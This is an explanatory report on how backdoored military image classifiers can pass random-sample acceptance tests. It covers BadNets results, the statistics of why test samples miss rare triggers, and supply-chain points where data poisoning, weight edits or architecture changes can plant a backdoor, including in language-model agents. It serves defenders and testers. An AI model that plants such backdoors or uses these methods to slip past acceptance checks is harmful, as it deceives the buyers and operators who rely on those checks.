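# Backdoored military AI models that pass random-sample acceptance tests

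## Backdoored models and military acceptance tests

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately added and that appears only when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works normally. US government papers often call a backdoor a "trojan". Armed forces often buy models from contractors and rely on tests to decide which ones to take into service, but a test made up of ordinary inputs without the trigger will not reveal a backdoor.

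In a hypothetical case, a contractor delivers a model that labels vehicles in drone images as military or civilian. The buyer tests it on 3,000 images drawn at random from drone footage, each showing one vehicle, and it labels nearly all of them correctly. But someone involved in the training has trained the model to label a military vehicle as civilian if it has a certain coloured panel on its roof. Hardly any vehicles have such a panel, so probably none of the 3,000 images shows one.

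NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar example, in which a model fails to detect a parked plane because a red X lies next to it. IARPA, which funds high-risk research for US intelligence services, describes another in *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024). There, a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues treats anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

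### How a classifier learns

Developers train the drone model to tell army trucks from delivery trucks using images that people have already labelled, instead of writing rules for it. For each image, the model produces a score for each possible label. A training program calculates how far the scores are from the label a person gave (the "loss"), then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called its weights, to reduce the loss. Training ends when, after many passes through the images, the adjustments stop helping.

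Most image classifiers are neural networks, which apply the weights in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before it, aᵢ₋₁, multiplies them by its weights wᵢ, adds some constants bᵢ (which training also sets, and which count as weights here), and passes the result through a simple function φ:

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

The classifier's first layer takes the pixels as input, and its last layer gives a probability for each label. The classifier then picks the most probable label. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the total loss over all the training examples. That total depends only on how well the outputs match the labels, whether or not the labels are true. If the training images include army trucks with a roof panel and the label "civilian", then weights that classify those trucks as civilian have a lower loss than weights that don't. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*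 (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example in which a few extra pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them are labeled "speed limit sign".

In ordinary software, a reviewer could look for the line that returns "civilian" when the panel is present, but a neural network has no such line. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, likewise distinguishes hand-coded decision logic from logic that a system derives from its training data. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of weights, according to the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and these weights generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. Some tools estimate which parts of an image most influenced a given output, but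 they need an image to analyze, and a buyer who has never seen the trigger has no triggered image to give them.

### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoored model's clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that it handles correctly. Its attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger on which it does what the attacker wants. The attacker wants both rates to be high, and a single model can achieve this.

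The second rate depends on which inputs are counted. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of IARPA's TrojAI research programme on backdoor detection, describes triggers that work on only one class of object. In the drone case, the attacker wants military vehicles with the panel to be classified as civilian. The model would classify a family car with the same panel as civilian anyway, so counting it as a success would overstate how well the attack works. IARPA also points out that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, because otherwise users would notice the model's odd behaviour in everyday operation and become suspicious.

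All classifiers also make mistakes that have nothing to do with a backdoor. The drone model, for example, will mislabel some vehicles in shadow or half under trees. Reese and colleagues note that when a network consistently gets one category wrong, it can be difficult to tell whether somebody planted that behaviour or the network is just badly trained. Throughout TrojAI, detectors raised false alarms over ordinary errors of this kind.

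Bad training data, whether from carelessness or malice, can also make a model worse in general. A normal test can detect this because the model's score drops. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) draws a comparison with an earlier attack on a model that many users trained jointly. An attacker who corrupted 10% of the training data could get one class of input misclassified 99% of the time, but anyone who tested the finished model on held-out data would probably notice its poor performance.

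Adversarial examples are the attack most similar to backdoors. The attacker leaves the model untouched and searches for a change to the input, often too small for a person to see, that makes the finished model err. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a non-malicious model. A backdoor requires someone to tamper earlier with the data, the training or the weights, but it lets the attacker choose any trigger, including one that looks innocent. Reese and colleagues explain that if a patch on an image makes a model fail badly, either attack could be the cause. The two lead a buyer to different suspects, since an adversarial example requires no access to the supplier. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to survive any fix for adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and treat that input differently.

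### BadNets

Reese and colleagues credit the 2017 paper with introducing backdoor attacks on image classifiers. Its networks are small by present standards and its figures are out of date, but its scenario is still very close to the one a military buyer faces.

A user designs a network and pays an outside trainer to find the weights. She doesn't fully trust the trainer, so she keeps back a set of labelled images that the trainer never sees, and accepts the model only if its accuracy on them reaches a target, a*. A malicious trainer must return weights that reach a* on these unseen images but give wrong answers when the trigger appears. He can train the network however he likes but can't change its design, so he can't add a separate trigger detector, and the original network's weights must both classify ordinary images and respond to the trigger.

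Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, which a normally trained network classified with 99.5% accuracy. Their triggers were a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of pixels, in a corner that is otherwise always dark. They added triggered images with false labels to the training data and trained 90 networks, one for each way of mislabelling one digit as another. With the single-pixel trigger, the error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above the normally trained network's, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In another version, they trained a network to read each triggered digit as the next one up. It mislabelled over 99% of triggered images, and its average error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly below the normally trained network's 0.50%.

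BadNets also tested the attack on road signs, using 8,612 images of American stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker, roughly the size of a Post-it note, of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. It was meant to make the model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

| Network | Clean accuracy, average over sign types | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Attack success rate, stop signs with sticker |
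|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow-square backdoor | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb backdoor | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower backdoor | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues stress average accuracy, on which all three backdoored networks look acceptable and one beats the clean network. On speed-limit signs, however, all three lost accuracy, and the bomb version lost 12 points. A buyer who asked for results by class might have noticed a problem if she also had a clean network for comparison, which few buyers do. Even then, she could not have known that the cause was a backdoor.

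The stickers obscured the signs a little, but not enough to explain the backdoored network's errors. In a further experiment, the yellow square lowered the accuracy of the network without a backdoor from 90.0% to 82.0%. The accuracy of a network with a backdoor meant to produce any wrong label fell to 1.3%. The team also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This test of one sign in one place shows that a physical trigger can work, but is little evidence of how often it would.

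The researchers also found groups of neurons in one of the road-sign network's later layers that became active only when the trigger was present. They found these neurons by comparing the network's activity on clean and triggered images, which they could do because they had made the trigger themselves. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger couldn't make that comparison.

In a last experiment, Gu and colleagues tested what happens when a buyer adapts a pretrained model (one already trained on other data). They took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, better than the 72.7% of a network adapted from one without a backdoor. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy dropped to 61.6%, while the other network's dropped only to 70.2%. The backdoor had survived the retraining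 in a weaker form.

TrojAI's evaluators have since planted backdoors in thousands of models, so the earlier results were not peculiar to one laboratory. TrojAI's programme manager, Kristopher Reese, said in the IARPA article that models "can be trojaned with relative ease", while detection can be more difficult, especially in larger models.

### How a military buyer accepts a model

Military acceptance testing works broadly like the check in BadNets. The buyer states a requirement, withholds labelled data from training, runs the model on that data and compares the result with a pass mark.

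The Department of Defense manual divides the data into four sets. Developers use the training set to teach the model and the validation set to tune it. A test set, which developers and government testers share, measures what the model can do after training. The independent test set shares no images with the other three, and developers don't see it. It should represent real operations and include conditions that were missing from the training data. Developers can repeat the training until the model reaches the required figures, so a model that arrives for acceptance has usually passed a similar test already. The Department of Defense guidebook says 10 to 30 percent of the data is typically set aside for testing.

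Besides accuracy, the simplest measure, the guidebook includes precision and recall. For the drone model, precision is the share of vehicles labelled military that are military, and recall is the share of military vehicles that the model labels military. The roof-panel backdoor lowers recall, but the measured figure falls only if the test includes vehicles with the panel.

The contractor supplies the model, though others may have built much of it. A scientist quoted by Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that helps evaluate TrojAI's detectors, says the best models are so expensive to train that people often buy them pretrained from third parties, and that even those who train their own typically use some data from elsewhere. Either practice could introduce a backdoor. The training data may come from the government or belong to the contractor. If it belongs to the contractor, how much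 of it the government can see depends on the contract. Keeping the independent test set secret stops a contractor from training the model to pass that test, but it does little against a backdoor, because the attacker doesn't need to know the test images and, in BadNets, never saw them.

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends more than scoring a model on a random sample. It advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, to search for failures between the planned test points, and to verify several properties of a dataset, including that it is free of data poisoning. As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its test and evaluation policies for weapon systems by the end of the year, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

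The drone buyer runs the simple version of the test, under a contract that requires 95% accuracy. The buyer can't see the training data, but can give the model any image and read the label it returns. Not every programme has this access. In some systems, according to the guidebook, the government cannot query the model separately from the equipment around it. The buyer's model labels 2,880 of the 3,000 vehicles correctly, or 96%, and passes. If none of the 3,000 had the panel on its roof, the 96% is an estimate of clean accuracy, and the buyer has no measurement of the attack success rate.

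## Why a random sample almost never contains the trigger

The drone buyer's 3,000 images probably include no military vehicle with a coloured panel on its roof. The probability depends on how common such vehicles are in the footage and how many images the buyer draws.

### The chance of meeting the trigger

Let q be the trigger frequency, the probability that an image drawn at random from the footage contains the trigger. For this backdoor, q counts only military vehicles with the panel. Let a be the attack success rate. An image causes a triggered failure if it contains the trigger (probability q) and the backdoor then works (probability a), so the probability of a triggered failure is qa for each image. The probability of no triggered failure is 1 − qa for one image and (1 − qa)ⁿ for n images drawn independently. The probability of at least one is therefore

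1 − (1 − qa)ⁿ

The table shows the results for a backdoor that always works (a = 1).

| Trigger frequency in the test population | Chance of a triggered failure in 3,000 images | Images needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | about 3 million |
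| 0 | 0% | no number is enough |

The attack success rate has little effect on the sample size needed. If the backdoor worked only 90% of the time, as with the yellow square in BadNets, the 3 million images in the fifth row would become 3.3 million. The trigger's frequency matters far more, and the attacker can keep it low by choosing a rare trigger.

An attacker can aim for a frequency of zero. In the digit experiment, Gu and colleagues checked that the corner holding their trigger was dark in every clean image, so no clean test image could set off the backdoor. They concluded that validation testing alone could not detect the attack. Someone attacking a military buyer can't check the buyer's images, but can choose a colour and pattern that nobody paints on a roof. Some triggers do occur in ordinary scenes, so their q is above zero. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an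 Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) assumes that a defender typically has only a small set of clean inputs, which puts the defender in the last row of the table.

### What a test without failures establishes

Armed forces use the same arithmetic to accept missiles, radios and vehicles, a practice engineers call reliability demonstration. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation of System Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability* (1982) is a primer on it for people who buy weapons. *TOP 1-1-030* (2008), a US Army test procedure, has an appendix on using the binomial distribution, which describes the number of failures in a series of independent pass-or-fail trials.

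ReliaSoft, which makes reliability software, lists the binomial equation among the most common ways to design such a test. Its example is a missile, which is used once and either works or fails. If each missile works with probability R, then n missiles all work with probability Rⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the missiles are at least 95% reliable, a buyer solves 0.95ⁿ = 0.05 for n and rounds up, so the buyer must fire 59 missiles without a failure.

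A drawback of these tests, as the textbook chapter *Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration* points out, is that a single failure can ruin the whole demonstration. The drone model made 120 errors, so it would fail any test that allowed none, but its buyer can still use the method for a narrower kind of error. Suppose an analyst reviews the 120 errors and finds that they all involve vehicles in shadow or half under trees. None is a critical failure, meaning a military vehicle in plain view that the model labelled civilian.

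If critical failures occur at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that the buyer can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 3,000 images, it gives an upper bound of 0.1%. The documentation for the *reliability* software package gives nearly the same example, in which demonstrating 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence takes 2,995 items without a failure. A buyer who wants more confidence can replace the 3 with a larger number, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* describes for medical trials. At 99% confidence, the number is 4.6, and the bound for 3,000 images rises to 0.15%.

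The bound applies to the average failure rate over the population the buyer sampled, here the archive of drone footage, with its particular places, seasons, cameras and vehicles. A rate of 0.1% could mean that the model fails on one in a thousand vehicles of all kinds, or that it always fails on some group that makes up a thousandth of the footage. For a backdoor, the test limits only the product qa. If q is 1 in 10,000, a can be 100% and the test will still show no triggered failure 74% of the time.

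The bound is looser for military vehicles, which matter most. If they make up a tenth of the vehicles in the footage, the sample contains about 300 of them, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the share that the model critically mislabels.

The bound assumes that the images are independent, but frames from one flight often show the same vehicles in the same light. If the 3,000 images came from 100 flights, and a trigger tended to appear either throughout a flight or not at all, the buyer would have closer to 100 independent observations than 3,000, and the bound for 100 is 3%.

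Here, "95% confidence" means that if the critical failure rate were above 0.1%, a test of this size would come out clean less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the model has no backdoor. Suppose that before the test the buyer believed there was a 1% chance of a backdoor whose trigger appears in one image in a million. Such a backdoor would produce no failure in 99.7% of tests, so by Bayes' rule a clean result would lower the buyer's estimate only from 1% to 0.997%.

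### In use, the attacker sets the frequency

A British defence reliability manual from the Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS) notes that most of the population may not have been built yet at the time of a reliability test. The buyer tests early missiles to learn about later ones, which is reasonable if the factory keeps making them in the same way. Every copy of a model has the same weights, but the inputs vary, so the relevant population is the images the model will process in service, which don't exist yet when it is tested. Some of those images will show enemy vehicles, and the enemy decides what those vehicles look like.

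An enemy who knows the trigger can leave its trucks plain for years and then put panels on all of them on the morning of an attack. For those trucks, the trigger frequency rises from one in a million to nearly 100%. If the attack success rate is 90%, the model labels about 18 of the first 20 trucks as civilian. The buyer's estimate of 96% accuracy was correct for the archive but did not predict the model's accuracy during the attack.

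Ordinary changes in conditions can also make a test result misleading. A model tested on summer footage may do worse in snow. But the weather isn't chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses, and testers can plan for winter. With a backdoor, the enemy can create the trigger on purpose, when and where a failure would do the most damage.

Triggered inputs can therefore matter even if very few of them occur in service. The Department of Defense guidebook makes a related point about accuracy. For example, a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack would be useless even though it would be right 99.99999% of the time.

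### How ordinary errors hide a triggered failure

The formula gives the chance that a triggered failure occurs during the test, but the buyer still has to notice it. The drone contract allows a 5% error rate, so a model that only just meets it will get about 150 of the 3,000 images wrong even without a backdoor. Chance typically moves that number by about 12 in either direction, so the buyer couldn't infer a backdoor from one or two extra errors.

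Suppose the trigger appears in one image in 10,000 and always works. It raises the error rate from 5% to about 5.01%. To detect the difference from scores alone, a buyer could run the suspect model on one group of images and a clean model on another, then compare the error rates p₂ and p₁. The usual formula for the size of each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

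The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With error rates of 5% and 5.01%, each group needs about 75 million images. Only 30,000 images are needed for a 95% chance that the trigger appears and works at least once, so most of the 75 million are needed to tell triggered failures from ordinary ones. If the trigger added only one error per million images, each group would need about 750 billion images.

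*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses the formal term "statistic-access undetectable" for a backdoor that a tester can't detect from summary figures alone, such as a model's average loss.

A buyer who looks at individual errors can do much better. One method is differential testing, which the Department of Defense manual lists as an option for testers. The tester gives the same inputs to two similar systems and investigates where their outputs differ. With a second drone model from an unrelated supplier, the buyer could set aside the images that both models misclassify and examine those that only one gets wrong. A truck in bright sunlight that only one model labels civilian would stand out. The method would miss the backdoor if both models had it, which might happen if both suppliers started from the same pretrained model.

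An analyst could also simply read through all 120 errors in an afternoon. If one shows an army truck in plain view with an orange panel on its roof, the analyst might suspect the panel and try it on other trucks. The truck's camouflage, the angle or the background could equally be to blame, and the analyst has only one example. If analysts recognise a triggered failure with probability r, the chance of recognising at least one falls to

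1 − (1 − qar)ⁿ

If a trigger appears once in a million images, a sample of 3 million would contain about three triggered failures and, at the drone model's 4% error rate, about 120,000 ordinary errors.

### Larger and better-chosen samples

A large programme could pay to test 3 million images. Running the model on them is cheap, so the main expense is labelling. At ten seconds an image, labelling takes about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of one person's work. A sample that size would have a good chance of including a one-in-a-million trigger, but no chance of including one that is absent from the footage, and the buyer can't know in advance which case applies.

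Stratified sampling makes better use of the same number of images. The buyer divides the population into groups, or strata, such as vehicle types or seasons, and draws a chosen number of images from each. Suppose again that a tenth of the vehicles are military and that one vehicle in a million is a military vehicle with the panel. The panel then appears on one military vehicle in 100,000. If the buyer spends all 3,000 images on military vehicles, the chance of seeing a triggered failure rises from 0.3% to 3%. For a 95% chance, the buyer needs about 300,000 military images instead of 3 million mixed ones.

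The gain from stratified sampling depends on choosing strata in which the trigger is more common. If the trigger is a roof panel that trucks and cars have equally often, sampling them separately does little to find it. A stratum for "vehicles with unusual objects on the roof" would help a great deal, but the buyer would have to guess that the trigger might be such an object before creating it.

Combinatorial testing has the same limitation. The Department of Defense manual describes it as a way to systematically test interactions between input parameters. If a tester describes each scene by ten features with four possible values each, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. A few dozen well-chosen scenes are enough to cover every pair of values, which helps find failures such as those on tanks in fog. But if roof panels are not among the ten features, the model can pass tests of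 all million combinations without revealing the backdoor.

The manual also tells testers to consider how diverse the test data are and whether combinations of features found in real operations are missing from them. Both checks help a test find ordinary weaknesses, but they can expose a backdoor only if its trigger is among the conditions the testers are trying to cover.

The Department of Defense guidebook accepts that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. With older systems, engineers often had a theory of how performance varies, so they could test at a few points and infer the rest. A radar's detection range changes smoothly with the size of the target. The guidebook notes that machine learning has no such predictive theory and that small changes in the input can produce unpredictable behaviour. A backdoor is an extreme case, because correct results on a thousand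 plain trucks don't show how the model will handle a truck with a panel.

### Field trials and simulation

Testers could respond by testing the system in realistic conditions instead of on archived images. The Department of Defense manual already partly requires this through its independent test set, which must also allow for spurious or erroneous inputs and should grow over time. The manual implements DoD Instruction 5000.98, which the Department of War's *DoWI 3600.03* (2026) still cited as a basis for testing in July 2026. The manual mainly covers models trained on labelled examples and leaves out generative AI until test procedures for it mature.

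Field trials can reveal problems that an image archive can't, such as a camera that blurs when the drone turns. They can also include a trigger that is common in the field but rare in the archive. But field trials are small. If a trial includes 40 military vehicles and the model gets them all right, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still about 7%. The vehicles also usually belong to the buyer's own side, whose crews have no reason to fit the enemy's panel.

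Simulation removes the limit on the number of test images. The manual calls for a mix of live, virtual and constructive testing, which combines real equipment with simulated equipment and forces, partly so that testers can cover rare and dangerous conditions. A simulator could render 3 million trucks overnight, correctly labeled without an analyst. But every object in those scenes comes from a prebuilt library. If the library has no roof panels, q is zero in the simulation, no matter how many images it produces.

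The National Academies, in a report for the US Air Force, call backdoor attacks "particularly insidious" and recommend red-teaming, in which a friendly team plays the enemy and attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The Department of Defense manual likewise requires live-fire testing of AI systems to include data poisoning. A red team that manages to poison a contractor's training data has shown that a real enemy might do the same, but not whether one already has. To find out whether the delivered model already contains a backdoor, the team needs to test it with the right trigger.

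### Testing guessed triggers

The buyer can add suspected triggers to test images instead of waiting for one to turn up. Checking a candidate trigger takes only a few example inputs, according to *DeBackdoor* (2025), which describes a detection method for buyers who can run a model but can't look inside it. If the drone model labels ten army trucks correctly, then labels nine of them civilian once a panel is added, the buyer has strong evidence that the panel is responsible.

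Finding a trigger by chance can take a very large number of guesses. A very simple trigger might be a patch of four by four pixels, each either black or white, which allows 2¹⁶, or 65,536, different patterns. The patch can also be anywhere in the image, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 221 × 221, or 48,841, positions for it. That makes about 3.2 billion combinations of pattern and position. A buyer who tried each combination on ten images would need about a year with a computer that classifies 1,000 images a second.

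A buyer with many computers could do that. But if each of the 16 pixels can have any of eight colours, there are 8¹⁶ patterns, about 280 trillion, and testing them all would take the same computer over four billion years. Allowing larger patches, curved shapes and real objects increases the number further. For language models, Reese and colleagues say that the number of possible text inputs makes traditional detection methods computationally infeasible. A vocabulary of 50,000 words already allows 125 trillion three-word sequences.

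These counts overstate the difficulty in one way, because a guess often doesn't have to be exact. Gu and colleagues trained their road-sign network on images with a yellow square pasted in by computer, and it still responded to a photograph of a real Post-it note. One well-chosen test patch may therefore detect many similar triggers. That number depends on the model and how the attacker trained it, so the buyer can't calculate how many triggers a given set of guesses has ruled out.

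Random guessing is also less efficient than searching. Fuzz testing, another technique in the manual, feeds a system random and unexpected inputs. If exactly one of the 65,536 black-and-white patches works, and the buyer already knows its position, random guessing takes about 196,000 tries for a 95% chance of finding it, since some guesses repeat. DeBackdoor uses the results of earlier tries to build better candidates. Such methods can find triggers that nobody would have guessed, but they can't find every trigger. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors give their maker access to inputs that nobody else can feasibly find.

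Despite these limits, testing guessed triggers is worth doing, because a military buyer has some idea of what an enemy could use. Analysts might list 200 plausible markings, such as panels, tarpaulins and painted symbols. The buyer then adds each marking to 50 images of military vehicles that the model already labels correctly, which takes only 10,000 runs in total. If a marking changes none of its 50 labels, its attack success rate is below about 6% at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. This result applies only to markings on the list, at the sizes, angles and positions tested.

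### When the supplier provides the test data

So far the buyer has drawn the test images independently of the supplier. If the supplier provides them, the supplier also controls the trigger frequency. A malicious supplier can remove every image that contains the trigger. This makes q zero, and the zero-failure bound then applies only to the images the supplier chose to include. The supplier can also leave out vehicles in shadow or under trees, which raises the measured clean accuracy.

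A supplier who doesn't know about the backdoor can put poisoned images in the test set. Developers commonly set aside part of the training dataset for testing. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 1% of that dataset with pictures of army trucks with roof panels, labeled "civilian". The Department of Defense guidebook advises checking that the training and test portions are statistically similar, so a proper split puts about the same share of poisoned images in each. In a test set of 3,000 images, about 30 will show the trigger.

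The trigger now appears often, but the backdoored model's answers are scored as correct because both the model and the answer key label the 30 trucks civilian. A clean model that recognises them as military would lose a percentage point. The detection formula no longer applies, because it holds only if the test labels are true.

To avoid this, the buyer has to collect the test images separately or at least relabel them. Under the Department of Defense manual, each programme appoints a "trusted agent" to help maintain the test sets and keep the independent one from developers. Relabelling would also help the buyer find the poisoned images. Analysts who labelled the 3,000 images without seeing the supplier's labels would disagree with those labels on about 30 trucks, all with the same panel on the roof.

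## Where in the supply chain a backdoor can enter

Many people and companies handle the drone model's footage, weights and software before it reaches its buyer, and any of them could add a backdoor. Relabelling the test images helps against false labels, but an attacker can add a backdoor without using false labels, or even images.

### Poisoned data, altered weights and altered architecture

Reese and colleagues divide backdoors into three categories according to what the attacker changes.

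In data poisoning, the attacker adds or changes training examples, and the developer unknowingly trains the backdoor into the model. The attacker never touches the model. Most published attacks work this way. The poisoned examples remain as evidence for as long as someone keeps the dataset.

An attacker with write access to the weights file can change the weights directly, without tampering with the training data. A search of the training images won't reveal this kind of backdoor. An inspector could compare the weights with an earlier copy, if a trustworthy one exists.

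A backdoor can enter through the network's architecture, meaning its layers and the operations they perform. Training sets the weights, but a programmer chooses the activation function, which each layer applies to its results. An attacker could replace this function with one that behaves differently when the trigger is present. The malicious trainer in BadNets couldn't do this, because the user had fixed the architecture. The change would be in the code that defines the network, which a reviewer can read. Retraining would produce new weights but leave the altered function in place.

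The drone model goes through nine stages at which someone could make such a change.

| Stage | Who has access | What they could change | Where a trace could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Drone crews, archive staff | Which footage developers receive | Original recordings, flight logs |
| Labelling | Annotators, their supervisors | Labels | Labels that contradict the images |
| Public datasets | Contributors, owners of the hosting sites | Images and labels | Differences from an older copy |
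| Pretrained model | Its developer, the hosting platform, anyone who republishes it | Data, weights, architecture | Differences from the original release |
| Contractor training | Engineers, system administrators, cloud provider | Data, weights, architecture | Training logs, saved copies of the weights |
| Fine-tuning | The same people, plus whoever supplies the new images | Mainly the new data and the weights | The new dataset, weights from before and after |
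| Compilation | Authors of the compiler, whoever runs it | The program that runs on the drone | The compiler's source code, the finished program |
| Hardware | Chip designers, component vendors, the factory | Circuits | The circuits themselves |
| Later updates | Contractor, repair staff, whoever controls the update server | Weights and any other software | Update logs, differences between versions |

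A clumsy attack at any of the nine stages might lower accuracy on trigger-free inputs enough for the buyer to notice, but a competent one wouldn't. The buyer's test therefore can't show that any stage was free of tampering.

### Footage, labels and public images

Drone crews and archive staff influence which footage developers see, though they don't set the labels. If every vehicle with a roof panel in the archive were civilian, a model could learn that a panel means "civilian" even though all the labels were true. Reese and colleagues describe an unintentional version of this, in which a model learns to associate cows with grass. An analyst couldn't tell from the archive alone whether someone had selected the footage on purpose, but the original recordings might show which flights were missing.

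Annotators can create a backdoor without editing any images. In what Reese and colleagues call a semantic backdoor, the attacker picks something that already appears in some images, such as a red car or a person wearing glasses, and mislabels a few of those images. An annotator on the drone project could do the same with army trucks that have panels, and a supervisor who noticed the wrong labels might blame carelessness.

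A second annotator would probably catch those false labels, but some poisoned data is correctly labelled. Reese and colleagues cite an attack called Poison Frogs, in which no individual training image looks suspicious or resembles the trigger. Relabelling the whole dataset would not remove the poisoned images.

A contractor without enough drone footage may add images from public datasets. Some of these datasets are too large for one server, so their creators spread them over many websites, and developers keep downloading from those sites for years. At the Black Hat security conference in 2023, Will Pearce pointed out that some of the sites' domains expire and go up for sale. An attacker who buys one can replace the images hosted there at any time. Developers could detect the switch by comparing the files with an older copy, but Reese and colleagues warn that these servers may go unchecked.

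### The pretrained model

The contractor probably starts from a pretrained model, whose developer could likewise have added a backdoor or unknowingly taken one in with the training data. Reese and colleagues describe BadEncoder, an attack that puts a backdoor in an image encoder, a general-purpose network that many vision systems build on. The backdoor carries over when developers adapt the encoder to different tasks.

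*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training can survive later training on clean data. The researchers trained language models from scratch on text, a small share of it poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. The attack worked better on larger models. These are text models, so the result doesn't show that a backdoor would survive in a drone classifier, but a contractor that started from a poisoned model would face the same problem even though its own data and training were clean.

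Someone between the original developer and the contractor could also alter the model. One method that Reese and colleagues describe doesn't need the original training data, because the attacker constructs substitute data from the model itself. Many developers download models from public platforms where anyone can publish an adapted version. In 2023, researchers edited a language model to give one false answer and uploaded it under a name that users might mistake for the real publisher's. The edited model performed normally on standard tests.

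Test scores may even lead a contractor to choose the backdoored version. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoored models built for coding agents, which write and run software. Training on poisoned examples implanted the backdoor but made the models worse at programming. A second round of training, which rewarded successful work, restored most or all of the lost skill and left the backdoor in place. The attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time, and some backdoored models scored higher on standard benchmarks than the clean model used for comparison.

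An attacker who publishes a model can't control who downloads it, so this route reaches the drone programme only if the contractor picks that model and the backdoor survives the contractor's training. The American road-sign backdoor survived retraining on Swedish signs, though in a weaker form. An attacker who works for the contractor doesn't depend on either condition.

### Inside the contractor

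An engineer who trains the drone model could poison the data, edit the weights or change the architecture. The engineer could also reorder the training images, which affects the model because training adjusts the weights after each small batch. *ImpNet*, by Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, lists reordering the training data among known backdoor attacks. Someone who checked every image and label would find nothing wrong, and only a record of the order could reveal the change.

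A backdoor can also enter during fine-tuning. For example, the contractor might adapt the finished model to a new region with 2,000 recent images. That dataset is much smaller than the original, so a few poisoned images make up a larger share of it. The new images may also come from a different source, such as a local partner, and the contractor may be in a hurry to use them.

An attacker can add a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, and the edit can be small. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe Lazarus, a method that rewrites the weights of neurons a language model hardly uses. These neurons stay almost inactive until the trigger appears, then make the model output the attacker's command. In one model, they changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the final block. The attack then worked on at least 98.8% of inputs with the trigger and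 never activated on the ordinary inputs they tried. On a larger model, it worked 51% to 84% of the time, depending on how many examples they used to prepare the edit. The edited larger model still scored close to the original on tests of mathematics and computer tasks.

Zeng and colleagues name an insider with permission to change the weights as one possible attacker. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that an outsider could get the same permission through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. The attacker needs only a small fraction of the computing power used to train the model, and little expertise. An AI agent, Claude Code, came up with the core idea of Lazarus in February 2026.

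Similar edits work on models that take images. In November 2026, researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities had AI agents backdoor five models that read both pictures and text. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports success rates of up to 100% and a cost of under $30 per backdoor. The agents changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights. Their triggers were too faint for a person to see, unlike a panel on a truck roof, which a camera has to pick up from the air.

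Comparing a model with its earlier version can reveal a direct edit, because a Lazarus-type edit changes a few groups of weights by a lot, while ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights. The drone buyer would need the contractor to provide that earlier version, and the insider must not have altered it too.

Contractors can also make it harder for one employee to insert a backdoor alone. Reese and colleagues point to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which gives staff access only to the systems they need and regularly replaces its computing environments. Replacing the environments limits how long an unauthorised change to one can last, but it wouldn't undo a change that had already reached the approved weights or data.

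### Compilation

Even if the contractor's data, weights and architecture are all clean, a program called a compiler still has to translate the model into machine code for the drone's chip. As it does this, the compiler merges and rearranges calculations to make them run faster.

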